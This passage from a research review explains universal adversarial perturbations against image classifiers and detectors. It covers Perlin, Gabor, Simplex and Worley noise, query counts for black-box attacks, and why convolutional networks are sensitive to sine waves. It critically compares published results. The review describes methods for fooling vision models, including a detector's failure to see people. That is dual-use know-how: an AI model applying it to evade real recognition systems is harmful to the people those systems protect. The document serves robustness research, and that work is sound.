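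A second pattern fools fewer new photographs than one might expect, because different patterns tend to fool the same ones. If patterns fooled photographs independently, almost no photograph would survive 1,000 patterns that each work about half the time. On Inception v3, 10.8% survived all 1,000 Gabor patterns and 6.4% survived all 1,000 Perlin patterns. The two kinds of noise also affect much the same photographs. In the longer paper, the correlation between a photograph's sensitivity to Perlin noise and to Gabor noise is between 0.89 and 0.92 on each network, although photographs that were already misclassified without noise raise this figure.

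### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues tested Simplex and Worley noise on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, with a budget of about 12. Co and colleagues also used three of the four networks. The fourth, labelled NAS in Yan and colleagues' work, has a layout chosen by a search algorithm rather than a human designer.

They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. They trained four networks themselves, including Network-in-Network (NIN), an early convolutional design, and SENet, which learns to give some of its internal channels more weight than others. The table shows universal evasion rates.

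| Images | Network | Simplex (three versions) | Worley, 50 points | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 49–51% | 59% | 63% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 58–61% | 63% | 62% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 54% | 61% | 62% |
| ImageNet | NAS | 35–36% | 40% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | NIN | 35–37% | 32% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 35–37% | 29% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 35–39% | 34% | 37% |
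| CIFAR-10 | SENet | 20–22% | 17% | 20% |

If the copy of Inception v3 tested with Worley and Simplex noise has the same starting error as the one Co and colleagues used, Worley noise with 100 points makes it misclassify at least 53% of the images it had classified correctly, and the strongest Simplex pattern at least 36%. Neither noise uses stripes or a sine colour map, so a pattern doesn't need bands to be universal.

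The NAS network holds up best on ImageNet, which Yan and colleagues take as a point in favour of automated network design. A lower error on clean photographs may explain some of its lead, but hardly all of it. Under Worley noise with 100 points, the NAS network's error is almost 22 percentage points lower than Inception v3's, so clean error could explain the whole gap only if the NAS network made almost no mistakes on clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, SENet does best, and Yan and colleagues suggest that its channel weighting may help. With only one network of each kind, it's hard to separate the effect of the design from the effects of other differences between the networks.

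The three Simplex rates for NIN and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 are identical to four decimal places. Two different networks are very unlikely to match that closely, so one set is probably a copying error.

A more serious problem is that Yan and colleagues get very different results when they test Inception v3 again, without any defence, as the baseline for their defence experiments. They say they kept the noise settings the same.

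| Noise on Inception v3 | Error in the attack experiment | Error in the defence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex (three versions) | 49–51% | 27% |
| Worley, 50 points | 59% | 67% |
| Worley, 100 points | 63% | 68% |

The two experiments used different software and perhaps different copies of the network. Differences in how the programs scale the noise can't fully explain why the results differ, because Simplex noise does much less damage in the defence experiment than in the other experiment, while Worley noise does more.

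The discrepancy matters because the paper's main claim is that both new noises beat Perlin noise. In the defence experiment, Perlin noise gives an error of 47% and Gabor noise 42%, so Simplex noise is by far the weakest of the four and only a little more harmful to the network than ordinary Gaussian noise, at 22%. Worley noise beats Perlin noise in both experiments, but the evidence that Simplex noise does is much weaker. The Perlin patterns in this comparison all had the same wavelength and sine frequency, so even the Worley result doesn't show that Worley noise beats a well-chosen Perlin pattern.

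### Small images

Tang and colleagues independently tested Perlin noise on both sizes of image. Random Perlin noise led to errors on 6,610 of 10,000 ImageNet images. They seem to have drawn new noise for each image, so this 66% is an average over many patterns rather than the error rate for a single one. It is close to what Co and colleagues found for the more effective half of their patterns on Inception v3.

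Tang and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-10, where they trained a ResNet-50 that labelled 80% of the clean images correctly. They fooled the network on 9,997 of 10,000 images when they searched for a Perlin pattern for each image separately. The success rate fell to 29% when they drew patterns at random from the range of parameters that had worked in the search. Nearly every small image is therefore vulnerable to some Perlin pattern, but the patterns that work differ from image to image. Tang and colleagues conclude that procedural noise no longer acts as a universal perturbation at this resolution.

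They point to the sine colour map, whose fine bands are lost in an image only 32 pixels wide. The number of categories may matter too. With 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog or kinds of fabric, there is usually a similar category that a photograph can be mistaken for. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong categories for each image, and some are as unlikely as "ship" for a horse.

Tang and colleagues' conclusion may be too general. In the defence experiments of Yan and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-56 labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under Gaussian noise, 63% under Perlin noise and only 48% to 51% under Simplex noise with a finer grid, 4 pixels instead of 40. Low resolution seems to weaken procedural noise without always making it ineffective, and how much depends on the network and on whether someone has adapted the pattern to the smaller picture.

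Results on Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixel images) suggest the same conclusion, although they come from attacks on single images. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes an attack that guesses at random, up to 1,000 times per image, and keeps the smallest perturbation that works. Successful perturbations were 63% smaller when the guesses were Perlin patterns instead of normally distributed noise. This crude method placed in the top ten of one track of a public competition in adversarial attacks.

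### Object detection and other tasks

An object detector has a harder job than a classifier because it has to draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. Co and colleagues tested YOLO v3, a fast detector from 2018, on 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes containing 80 categories of object. They used 1,000 random patterns each of Perlin, Gabor and random noise, again with a budget of 16.

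A detection counts as correct if its label is right and the area its box shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Mean average precision combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, averaged over the categories.

Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns cut mean average precision by half or more. Random noise left it at about 0.34. Gabor noise was weaker than Perlin noise on average, but the most damaging pattern was a Gabor pattern, which lowered the score to 0.09.

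For people, the most common objects in the images, Perlin noise sharply reduced recall and slightly raised precision. The detector drew fewer boxes around people, and those it drew were slightly more likely to be right, so the noise mostly hid people and seldom caused false detections. Missing people is the more worrying error for a surveillance camera or a self-driving car. For zebras, precision and recall both fell, so the detector missed real ones and reported false ones. All the scores improved for backpacks, books and toasters, but this may be chance, since the test images contained few of them.

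Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, used a single setting of Perlin noise to attack YOLOv5, a later version of the detector, on 999 COCO images with vehicles. Mean average precision fell 43%, from 0.486 to 0.278, under the same overlap rule that Co and colleagues used. Averaged over stricter rules as well, it also fell 43%, from 0.289 to 0.164.

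So Perlin noise still harms a newer detector, but this is weaker evidence than the YOLO v3 test. The budget was 30, nearly twice that of the YOLO v3 test, and the noise is plainly visible. Even so, the drop was smaller than most Perlin patterns caused in YOLO v3. Song and colleagues also didn't test random noise of the same strength, so it's unclear how much of the damage comes from the pattern's shape and how much from its strength.

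Other recent work uses Perlin noise as something other than a single faint, fixed pattern. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) shapes the noise into clouds and blends them into satellite images, where viewers expect clouds, so the perturbation can be visible as long as it looks plausible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) adds eight layers of Perlin noise to test images as a general check of robustness. One established training method, which prepares a model for small shifts in its data, coped fairly well with Gaussian noise but poorly with Perlin noise. The paper suggests that the method handles small, smooth changes better than patterns that stretch across the whole image.

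## How few queries does an attack with procedural noise need?

An attacker can use procedural noise without querying the model, because most random patterns already work fairly well. Queries help find a better pattern. The attacker can use them once to find a single pattern for many images, or use some to find a pattern for each image. Co and colleagues tried both on Inception v3 with a budget of 16.

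| What the attacker does | What the model must return | Queries | Result with Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a pattern at random | Nothing | None | Median universal evasion rate of 57.7% |
| Tunes one pattern on 50 images | Labels | About 5,000 in total | Universal evasion rate of 71.4% on 5,000 other images |
| Tunes a pattern for each image | Probabilities | At most 100 per image, and 7.0 on average when the attack succeeds | Success on 91.6% of images |

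The universal evasion rates include photographs that the network mislabels even without noise, but the 91.6% figure excludes them. Of the photographs that the network labels correctly without noise, the random pattern makes it mislabel at least 46%, and the tuned universal pattern at least 63%.

### Searching four parameters

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when every trial is expensive. After a few initial trials, it repeats three steps:

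1. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried setting and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near past trials and large far from them.
2. It calculates the expected improvement of untried settings, which is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero.
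3. It tries the setting with the highest expected improvement on the real model and adds the result to the record.

Only the last step costs queries. When Co and colleagues attacked single images, the score was the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so lower was better. If b is the lowest score so far, m is the prediction for a new setting and s is the standard deviation of that prediction, then

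expected improvement = s × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (b − m)/s.

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the best pattern so far has lowered the probability of the correct label to 0.40. For setting A, the Gaussian process predicts 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives an expected improvement of 0.022. For setting B, it predicts 0.45, which is worse than the current best, but the standard deviation of 0.15 raises the expected improvement to 0.038. The method therefore tries B next, since a bad result would use up only one query and a good one could complete the attack.

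This works well with four parameters because a small change in wavelength or sine frequency produces a similar texture, which usually has a similar effect on the network, so a few dozen trials can reveal a lot about the whole space. If the attacker searched all 268,203 colour values instead, almost every candidate would be far from every past trial, and the predictions would be nearly useless. The calculation would also become slow, because the time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials. Even with four parameters, Co and colleagues used a faster approximation for their attacks on single images.

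Co and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with L-BFGS, a common method that moves downhill from a random starting point. L-BFGS needs the slope of the score, which the attacker can estimate by finite differences, changing each parameter slightly, one at a time, and measuring how the score changes. With four parameters, each estimate takes about five evaluations. L-BFGS stops where no small step improves the score, even if much better settings exist elsewhere. The researchers restarted it from a new random point each time this happened, but found that it wasted many queries around poor settings.

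Finite differences on the pixels would take far more queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, report that estimating one full gradient for Inception v3 takes 268,204 queries. For a universal pattern, the attacker would need this for every training image, or about 13 million queries with 50 images. Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, list universal perturbations among the problems that call for a method with fewer queries. Their method estimates the full gradient only occasionally and takes measurements along a small set of perpendicular directions in between.

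### One pattern for many images

To tune a universal pattern, Co and colleagues scored each candidate by the share of a small training set that the network mislabelled. They then tested the best one on 5,000 other photographs. The table shows universal evasion rates.

| Training images | Perlin, Bayesian, on training images | Perlin, Bayesian, on others | Perlin, L-BFGS, on others | Gabor, Bayesian, on others | Gabor, L-BFGS, on others |
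|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 69.9% | 57.6% | 51.6% |
| 125 | 77.6% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| 250 | 71.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| 500 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 58.0% |

Tuning a pattern on 50 images is enough to make it work on thousands of others. The search adjusts only four parameters, so it can't fit the pattern closely to the training images. It still overfits slightly, as the tuned pattern fooled the network on 39 of the 50 training images (78.0%) but on 71.4% of the rest.

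Co and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimisation reliably beats L-BFGS. It did at every training size for Gabor noise. But for Perlin noise the two methods differ by one or two percentage points, and L-BFGS did better with 125 training images.

It is also unclear how much either method gains over trial and error. Among the 1,000 random Perlin patterns, one in 50 reached 70.2% or more, so an attacker who draws 100 patterns has about an 87% chance of getting at least one this good. The attacker would still have to identify it, and a score based on 50 images has a sampling error of about six points, so the pattern that scores best might be somewhat weaker. Bayesian optimisation has the same difficulty because it scores its candidates on the same few images. Co and colleagues don't report the result of keeping the best of 100 random patterns on the training set.

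For universal patterns, Co and colleagues count one evaluation of the whole training set as one "query". They write that Bayesian optimisation settled on its best pattern within 100 queries and L-BFGS within 250. With 50 training images, each query takes 50 calls to the model, so 100 queries take 5,000 calls. With 500 images, 100 queries take 50,000 calls, and the universal evasion rate is only 1.5 points higher.

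Finding a universal pattern takes 5,000 queries, after which the attacker can add it to any number of images without further queries. Tuning a pattern for each image takes about 15 queries per image on average, assuming failed attempts use their full allowance of 100. At that rate, 5,000 queries would be enough to attack roughly 340 images individually. For more images than that, the universal pattern takes fewer queries in total, but it fails more often.

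An attacker can also search for a universal pattern without restricting the search to a family of textures. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of patterns, combines the better ones and changes some values at random. Each pattern has a separate number for every colour value. After 64 generations, the perturbation had lowered accuracy from 76% to 31% on ResNet-50, from 70% to 41% on GoogLeNet and from 81% to 58% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The attack limits the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to any one pixel, so these figures aren't directly comparable with results at a budget of 16.

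### One pattern per image

For attacks on single images, where the search uses the network's probabilities, Co and colleagues compared their method with Ilyas and colleagues' bandit attack, then the most query-efficient attack they knew of. The bandit attack estimates the gradient from pairs of queries and moves the image a step at a time. To save queries, it treats each square tile of pixels as one unit, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. It also starts each gradient estimate from the previous one, because the gradient changes little between steps. Ilyas and colleagues reported 1,117 queries per success on Inception v3, with 4.6% of attacks failing, at a perturbation budget of about 13. Co and colleagues reran the attack on their own photographs at a budget of 16.

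| Attack | Query limit | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 100 | 19.8 | 71.7% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 70.1 | 86.5% |
| Perlin, random draws | 1,000 | 36.3 (computed differently) | 91.6% |
| Gabor, Bayesian | 100 | 9.8 | 83.1% |
| Gabor, Bayesian | 1,000 | 10.9 | 83.6% |
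| Gabor, L-BFGS | 100 or 1,000 | 6.0 | 44.7% |
| Gabor, random draws | 1,000 | 62.2 (computed differently) | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

Under a limit of 100 queries, Perlin noise with Bayesian optimisation far outperforms the bandit attack, partly because a perturbation needn't match the gradient closely. Ilyas and colleagues matched the gradient's sign in a random 20% of coordinates, chose the other signs at random, and still fooled Inception v3 on more than 60% of images in a single step. A texture of roughly the right kind may be close enough to fool a classifier on many photographs, whereas the bandit attack has to find that structure from scratch.

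Raising the query limit tenfold increases the success rate of Perlin noise by only 1.2 percentage points, probably because the family of patterns is small and contains none that works for some photographs. Co and colleagues give the same explanation. The bandit attack isn't restricted to a family of patterns, and with enough queries it overtakes Perlin noise.

Bayesian optimisation also misses some effective patterns. Random Gabor noise succeeded on 86.1% of images with 1,000 draws, but Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 83.6% with the same limit. So for at least 2.5% of all images, an effective Gabor pattern existed but the optimiser did not find it.

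The paper's text gives a success rate of 78.3% for Gabor noise with 9.8 queries, but its table of full results gives 83.1% for the same number of queries. The table is probably right, since the text also reports that both kinds of noise kept a success rate above 83%.

### Is it really 100 times cheaper?

Co and colleagues describe their attack as a 100-fold improvement in query efficiency. They compare an average of 8.4 queries for Perlin noise with 888 for the bandit attack. Both averages include only successful attacks, and the query limit was 1,000 for Perlin noise and 10,000 for the bandit attack.

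Averaging queries over only the successful attempts makes an attack look worse when it succeeds on difficult images. Ilyas and colleagues ran into this problem with one version of their attack. It needed 1,781 queries per success, slightly more than the 1,735 of an older method, but it failed half as often. On the images where the older method had succeeded, the newer attack needed only 1,214.

A fairer measure divides all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of images fooled. The figures below assume that every failed attack uses its full query allowance.

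| Query limit | Perlin, Bayesian | Bandit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 201 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 583 | 7 |
| 10,000 | not tested | 1,208 | |

Under equal query limits, the bandit attack needs 7 to 12 times as many queries per fooled image as Perlin noise, and it fools fewer images. The ratio approaches 100 only when the bandit attack has a much higher limit. With that limit, the bandit attack fools 96.9% of images, a rate Perlin noise doesn't match at any limit tested.

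The fivefold gain over random draws is similarly uncertain. For each photograph, Co and colleagues calculated the expected number of draws by dividing the 1,000 random patterns by the number that worked, then averaged over photographs. A few photographs on which very few patterns work dominate this average. A photograph on which only one pattern works adds 1,000 draws to the total, as much as 500 photographs on which half the patterns work. The 7.0 queries for Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, come from actual attacks limited to 100 queries each.

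All these attacks are untargeted, and a family of textures with four parameters is of little use to an attacker who wants one particular label. The results also come from one network, so the average of 7.0 may be quite different on others.

Yan and colleagues' comparison favours procedural noise even more. Untuned Simplex and Worley patterns fooled VGG-19 more often than two query-based attacks did. However, they stopped one of those attacks after 500 queries and the other after 1,000. The second attack changes individual pixel values, so 1,000 queries let it alter less than 1% of the 150,528 values in an image. The comparison supports using procedural noise when queries are scarce, but gives little evidence of which attack is stronger in general.

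### Perlin noise inside a larger search

Procedural noise can also guide a search over more than four parameters. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner and colleagues used it to speed up the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels and can target a label the attacker chooses.

The Boundary Attack starts from a photograph of the target category, such as an ocarina, and gradually turns it into the photograph under attack, such as a bell, while keeping the label "ocarina". It first finds a point between the two images where the label is about to switch. From there it takes a random sideways step, checks that the label is still "ocarina", and moves a little closer to the bell. The original method draws the sideways steps from a normal distribution, separately for each pixel. Most of these steps make no progress, and the attack often takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

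Brunner and colleagues drew the steps from Perlin noise instead and reshuffled its random gradients for each step. The final perturbation combines many patterns, so it can take shapes that no single Perlin pattern has. They also tried a mask that concentrates the changes where the two images still differ most, and they tried using another network's gradients to guide the search.

The test used Inception v3 and 1,000 images, each with a random target label. An attack counted as successful if the perturbation, measured as a vector, was no longer than a change of about 13 to every colour value.

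| Sideways steps | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Normal, with mask | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Normal, with gradient hints | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| Perlin noise | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| Perlin noise, with mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| Perlin noise, with both | 10% | 48% | 85% |

Perlin noise helped more than either of the other additions. With it, the attack got almost as far in 5,000 queries as the original did in 15,000. The median attack with Perlin noise alone still took 10,826 queries, far more than 7.0, because the task is much harder when the attacker gets no probabilities and needs one specific label out of 1,000. An earlier label-only attack that Brunner and colleagues ran for comparison needed a median of 2.48 million queries.

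They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. After 346 queries it labelled a photograph of a person as a bear, and after 1,000 it no longer reported the pedestrians in a street scene. These are single examples, and the perturbations were still visible. They also entered the Boundary Attack in the targeted track of the public competition where random Perlin guesses had reached the top ten of the untargeted track. Perlin noise reduced the median size of the attack's perturbations by 25%. Adding gradient hints brought the total reduction to 53%, and the combined attack came second.

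### Black-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

The bandit attack is no longer a good benchmark for query efficiency. Soon after it appeared, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced a much stronger attack in *Square Attack*, which does not estimate gradients. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it lowers the model's score for the correct label relative to the best wrong one, and uses smaller squares as it goes on. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, because the researchers had found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. Like procedural noise, these stripes are a simple texture that can be produced without any queries.

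In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) tested Square Attack on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of about 13 and a limit of 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.6% of images, with an average of 221 queries and a median of 31. Their own attack, RIBA, succeeded on 99.2%, with an average of 239 and a median of 66. RIBA trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work and uses it many times between queries, much as Bayesian optimisation uses its Gaussian process.

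Square Attack needs about a quarter of the bandit attack's 888 queries, with a smaller budget and a higher success rate. Perlin noise may still be a better choice for an attacker limited to ten or twenty queries per image, but Krone and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, and the budgets differ. On ViT-B/16, the median was 102 queries for Square Attack and 79 for RIBA. Krone and colleagues suggest that the striped start is less effective on transformers because they process an image in patches. Adversarial training makes a bigger difference. Against one of the most robust networks for small images, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of images, the same share as a strong white-box attack.

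*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) still uses Bandit and Square Attack as test cases. It adds a rule to both so that, after a few steps, the attack picks the wrong label that is currently ahead and pushes toward it. The rule raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 percentage points but didn't help the bandit attack.

Label-only attacks now also need fewer queries, partly because they start from better patterns. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that measures which frequencies vary most within the photograph and generates noise that emphasises the same frequencies, all without queries. Unlike a fixed Perlin pattern, this starting noise is different for every photograph. On ResNet-50, it had to change each colour value by about 20 on average before the label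 changed, compared with 93 for Gaussian noise. For half of the images, 18 was enough. The attack then refines the pattern by flipping whole patches from lighter to darker or back.

The lowest query counts come from attacks that learn in advance. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) describes one that made DenseNet-169 give a chosen wrong label to 93.71% of ImageNet images, with an average of 2.12 queries. It also reports a 64.05% success rate for targeted attacks on DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, with about 60 queries. These counts include only the queries for each image and leave out training, which Perlin noise doesn't need.

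## Which spatial frequencies disturb image classifiers most?

Researchers can measure how much each frequency changes a network's output by adding one sine wave at a time to a set of photographs. Perlin and Gabor patterns are sums of many sine waves, so the measurements give a first idea of which patterns should disturb the network.

In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) argued on theoretical grounds that convolution itself makes sine waves the most disturbing inputs. They then tested the idea by using single waves as universal perturbations.

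### Why convolution favours sine waves

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and computes the same weighted sum of neighbouring values at every position. Without an activation function, this is a linear operation. Every linear operation has a set of inputs, called singular vectors, that are at right angles to one another and whose outputs are also at right angles. The operation stretches or shrinks each singular vector by a factor called its singular value. Among perturbations of the same length, one pointing along the singular vector with the largest singular value changes the output most.

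To find the singular vectors of a convolution, take a row of N pixels and assume that the borders wrap around, so that the last pixel is next to the first. Let the input be a wave that completes k cycles across the row, written e^(2πikx/N) to cover sine and cosine together. If the filter gives weight w_m to the pixel m places to the right, the output at position x is

Σ w_m e^(2πik(x+m)/N) = e^(2πikx/N) × Σ w_m e^(2πikm/N).

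The last sum doesn't depend on x, so the output is the same wave with a different height and perhaps a sideways shift. The N possible waves are orthogonal, so they form a complete set of singular vectors, and the size of the sum for each wave is its singular value.

For example, if a filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour in a row of eight pixels, the factor is 2|sin(2πk/8)|.

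| Cycles across the row | Cycles per pixel | First four inputs | First four outputs | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0, −1, −1.41, −1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0, −1, 1.41, −1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This filter responds most to the middle frequency and not at all to uniform brightness or the finest stripes. Changing a single pixel by 1 changes two outputs by 1 each, so the filter amplifies the change by a factor of 1.41. A single-pixel change contains all frequencies equally, so the filter can never amplify it more than the wave it amplifies most.

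A filter with different weights would peak elsewhere. The argument therefore implies that the most sensitive directions are waves, but which waves depends on what the network has learned, and only experiments can determine that.

### From one layer to a whole network

Tsuzuku and Sato extended the result to other parts of a linear network:

- **Stacked layers.** Each layer passes a wave on as the same wave, so the factors multiply. With several colour channels, a singular vector is still a single wave, but its strength and position can differ between red, green and blue.
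- **Normalisation.** Once training is over, a normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which has the same effect as changing the filter's weights.
- **Skip connections.** These add a layer's input to its output. The sum of a wave and a scaled copy of it is again the same wave.
- **Stride.** A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second position. In the eight-pixel row, waves of one and five cycles have identical values at those positions, so the layer can't tell them apart. The singular vectors then become mixtures of waves, four at a time for a two-dimensional image.

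Tsuzuku and Sato describe these mixtures as combinations of "a few" waves, which is true of a single layer. But ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, which lets up to 1,024 waves share a singular vector, so the theory is much less specific about a deep network than about a single layer.

Real networks also violate the argument's assumptions. Activation functions typically set negative values to zero, which turns a single wave into a mixture of waves. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, has a similar effect. Most networks also surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping its borders. The argument concerns the perturbation of a given overall length that most changes a network's internal values, while an attacker wants to change the label and has a limit on each pixel. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may hold poorly in deep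 networks, and treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

### The single Fourier attack

Their attack uses a wave defined by two whole numbers, the number of cycles across the image and the number down it. It scales the wave to the perturbation budget, adds it equally to the red, green and blue channels, and clips the result to valid pixel values. The attacker tries each wave on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predicted labels. This requires only the model's top label for each image.

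An image 224 pixels wide allows about 25,000 different waves, so testing all of them on 50 images would take about 1.25 million queries. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest using Bayesian optimisation to search with fewer queries, but they don't report trying it.

On ImageNet, they used the same wave for every photograph and all four networks. These are the fool ratios:

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
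|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Random noise | 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Sine wave | 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sine wave | 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Sharp-edged stripes | 10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Sharp-edged stripes | 20 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

At a budget of 10, the wave changes at least twice as many labels as random noise does at 20, so its advantage comes from its shape. The same wave works on all four networks, but Tsuzuku and Sato chose it by averaging results from those networks, so the table doesn't show how well it would work on others.

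The sharp-edged version replaces each value of the wave with its sign, so every pixel changes by the full budget. This makes the perturbation's L2 norm about 1.4 times as large. It strengthened the attack on all four networks at a budget of 10, but on only two at a budget of 20.

With a separate wave for each network, the attack was even stronger on small photographs. At a budget of 10, it changed 51% to 82% of labels on CIFAR-10 and 72% to 96% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. It mostly failed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where it changed less than 1% of labels on three of the four networks even at a budget of 30.

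Tsuzuku and Sato point out that LeNet and DenseNet were more resistant than the other networks, which they attribute to max pooling. That explanation is doubtful, because VGG networks also use max pooling, and VGG had the highest fool ratio on CIFAR-100.

### Where the sensitive frequencies lie

A Fourier heat map shows the results for every wave. Each point represents one wave. The point's position gives the wave's frequency and direction, and its colour gives the share of images on which the wave succeeded.

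On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 20, Tsuzuku and Sato found that all four networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones. Universal perturbations that other researchers had computed from the networks' weights were also strong in this low-to-middle range. On the CIFAR datasets, hundreds of different waves each changed many labels.

For comparison, Tsuzuku and Sato raised one pixel at a time by the full range of 255, which changed almost no labels. This is hardly a fair test on ImageNet, where a wave with a budget of 20 has more than 12 times the L2 norm of the largest possible change to one pixel. On CIFAR, where they used a budget of 10, the norms are similar, so the comparison does support the idea that classifiers are especially sensitive to waves.

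### Networks without convolution

If convolution causes the sensitivity, a network without convolution should be less sensitive. Tsuzuku and Sato tested a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, in which every unit in a layer has a separate connection to every unit in the next. On most of the small-image datasets, its heat map had no sensitive spots like those of the convolutional networks.

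The control isn't perfect, because fully connected networks are also much less accurate on photographs. One trained in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) labelled 48.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a Wide ResNet, one of the convolutional designs in these studies, reaches about 96%.

Ortega Caro and colleagues hid a faint signal in the low, middle or high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images. The signal revealed each image's correct category. They then trained simple linear networks on these images. All the networks could use the signal when it was in the low frequencies. When it was in the high frequencies, a three-layer convolutional network with small filters reached 98% accuracy, while a fully connected network reached 41%, about what such a network achieves without any signal.

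A locally connected network, which also uses small filters but has different weights at each position, reached 55%. Small filters alone therefore don't explain the ability to use high frequencies. The network also has to apply the same filter at every position, which is what makes sine waves singular vectors.

### Why neighbouring frequencies act alike

The sensitive waves form patches on the heat maps instead of isolated points. The theory so far doesn't predict this, since each wave could have its own unrelated factor. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the patches to the filters' small size. A filter three pixels wide has only three weights in each row, too few to amplify one wave strongly while suppressing another of almost the same frequency.

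The example filter's factor changes gradually with frequency. Across 224 pixels, it is largest at 56 cycles and 99% as large at 60. Stacking layers sharpens the peak, but after 20 such layers, the factor at 60 cycles would still be 88% of the factor at 56.

To check the explanation, Tsuzuku and Sato trained single layers with 3 by 3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave. The layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. An attacker can therefore learn about many waves from a single trial, much as they can with the parameters of Perlin noise.

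### How strong are the waves?

Yin and colleagues drew heat maps at about the same time and reached a seemingly different result. They found that a normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their heat maps show the share of images misclassified and place the lowest frequencies at the centre, where Tsuzuku and Sato put the highest.

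The two studies also use waves of different strengths, which is easy to miss because they measure strength differently. Yin and colleagues give the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The square of a sine wave averages one half, so a wave of amplitude A on an image N pixels wide has the norm

v = A × N / √2, and therefore A = √2 × v / N.

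Yin and colleagues used a norm of 15.7 in each colour channel for their main ImageNet chart. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives an amplitude of 0.099, or about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Experiment | Image width | Norm per channel | Amplitude out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and Sato, ImageNet, weaker attack | 224 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, ImageNet, heat map | 224 | 12.4 | 20 |
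| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet, main heat map | 224 | 15.7 | 25 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet, strongest heat map | 224 | 40 | 64 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, CIFAR-10, heat map | 32 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, heat map | 32 | 4 | 45 |

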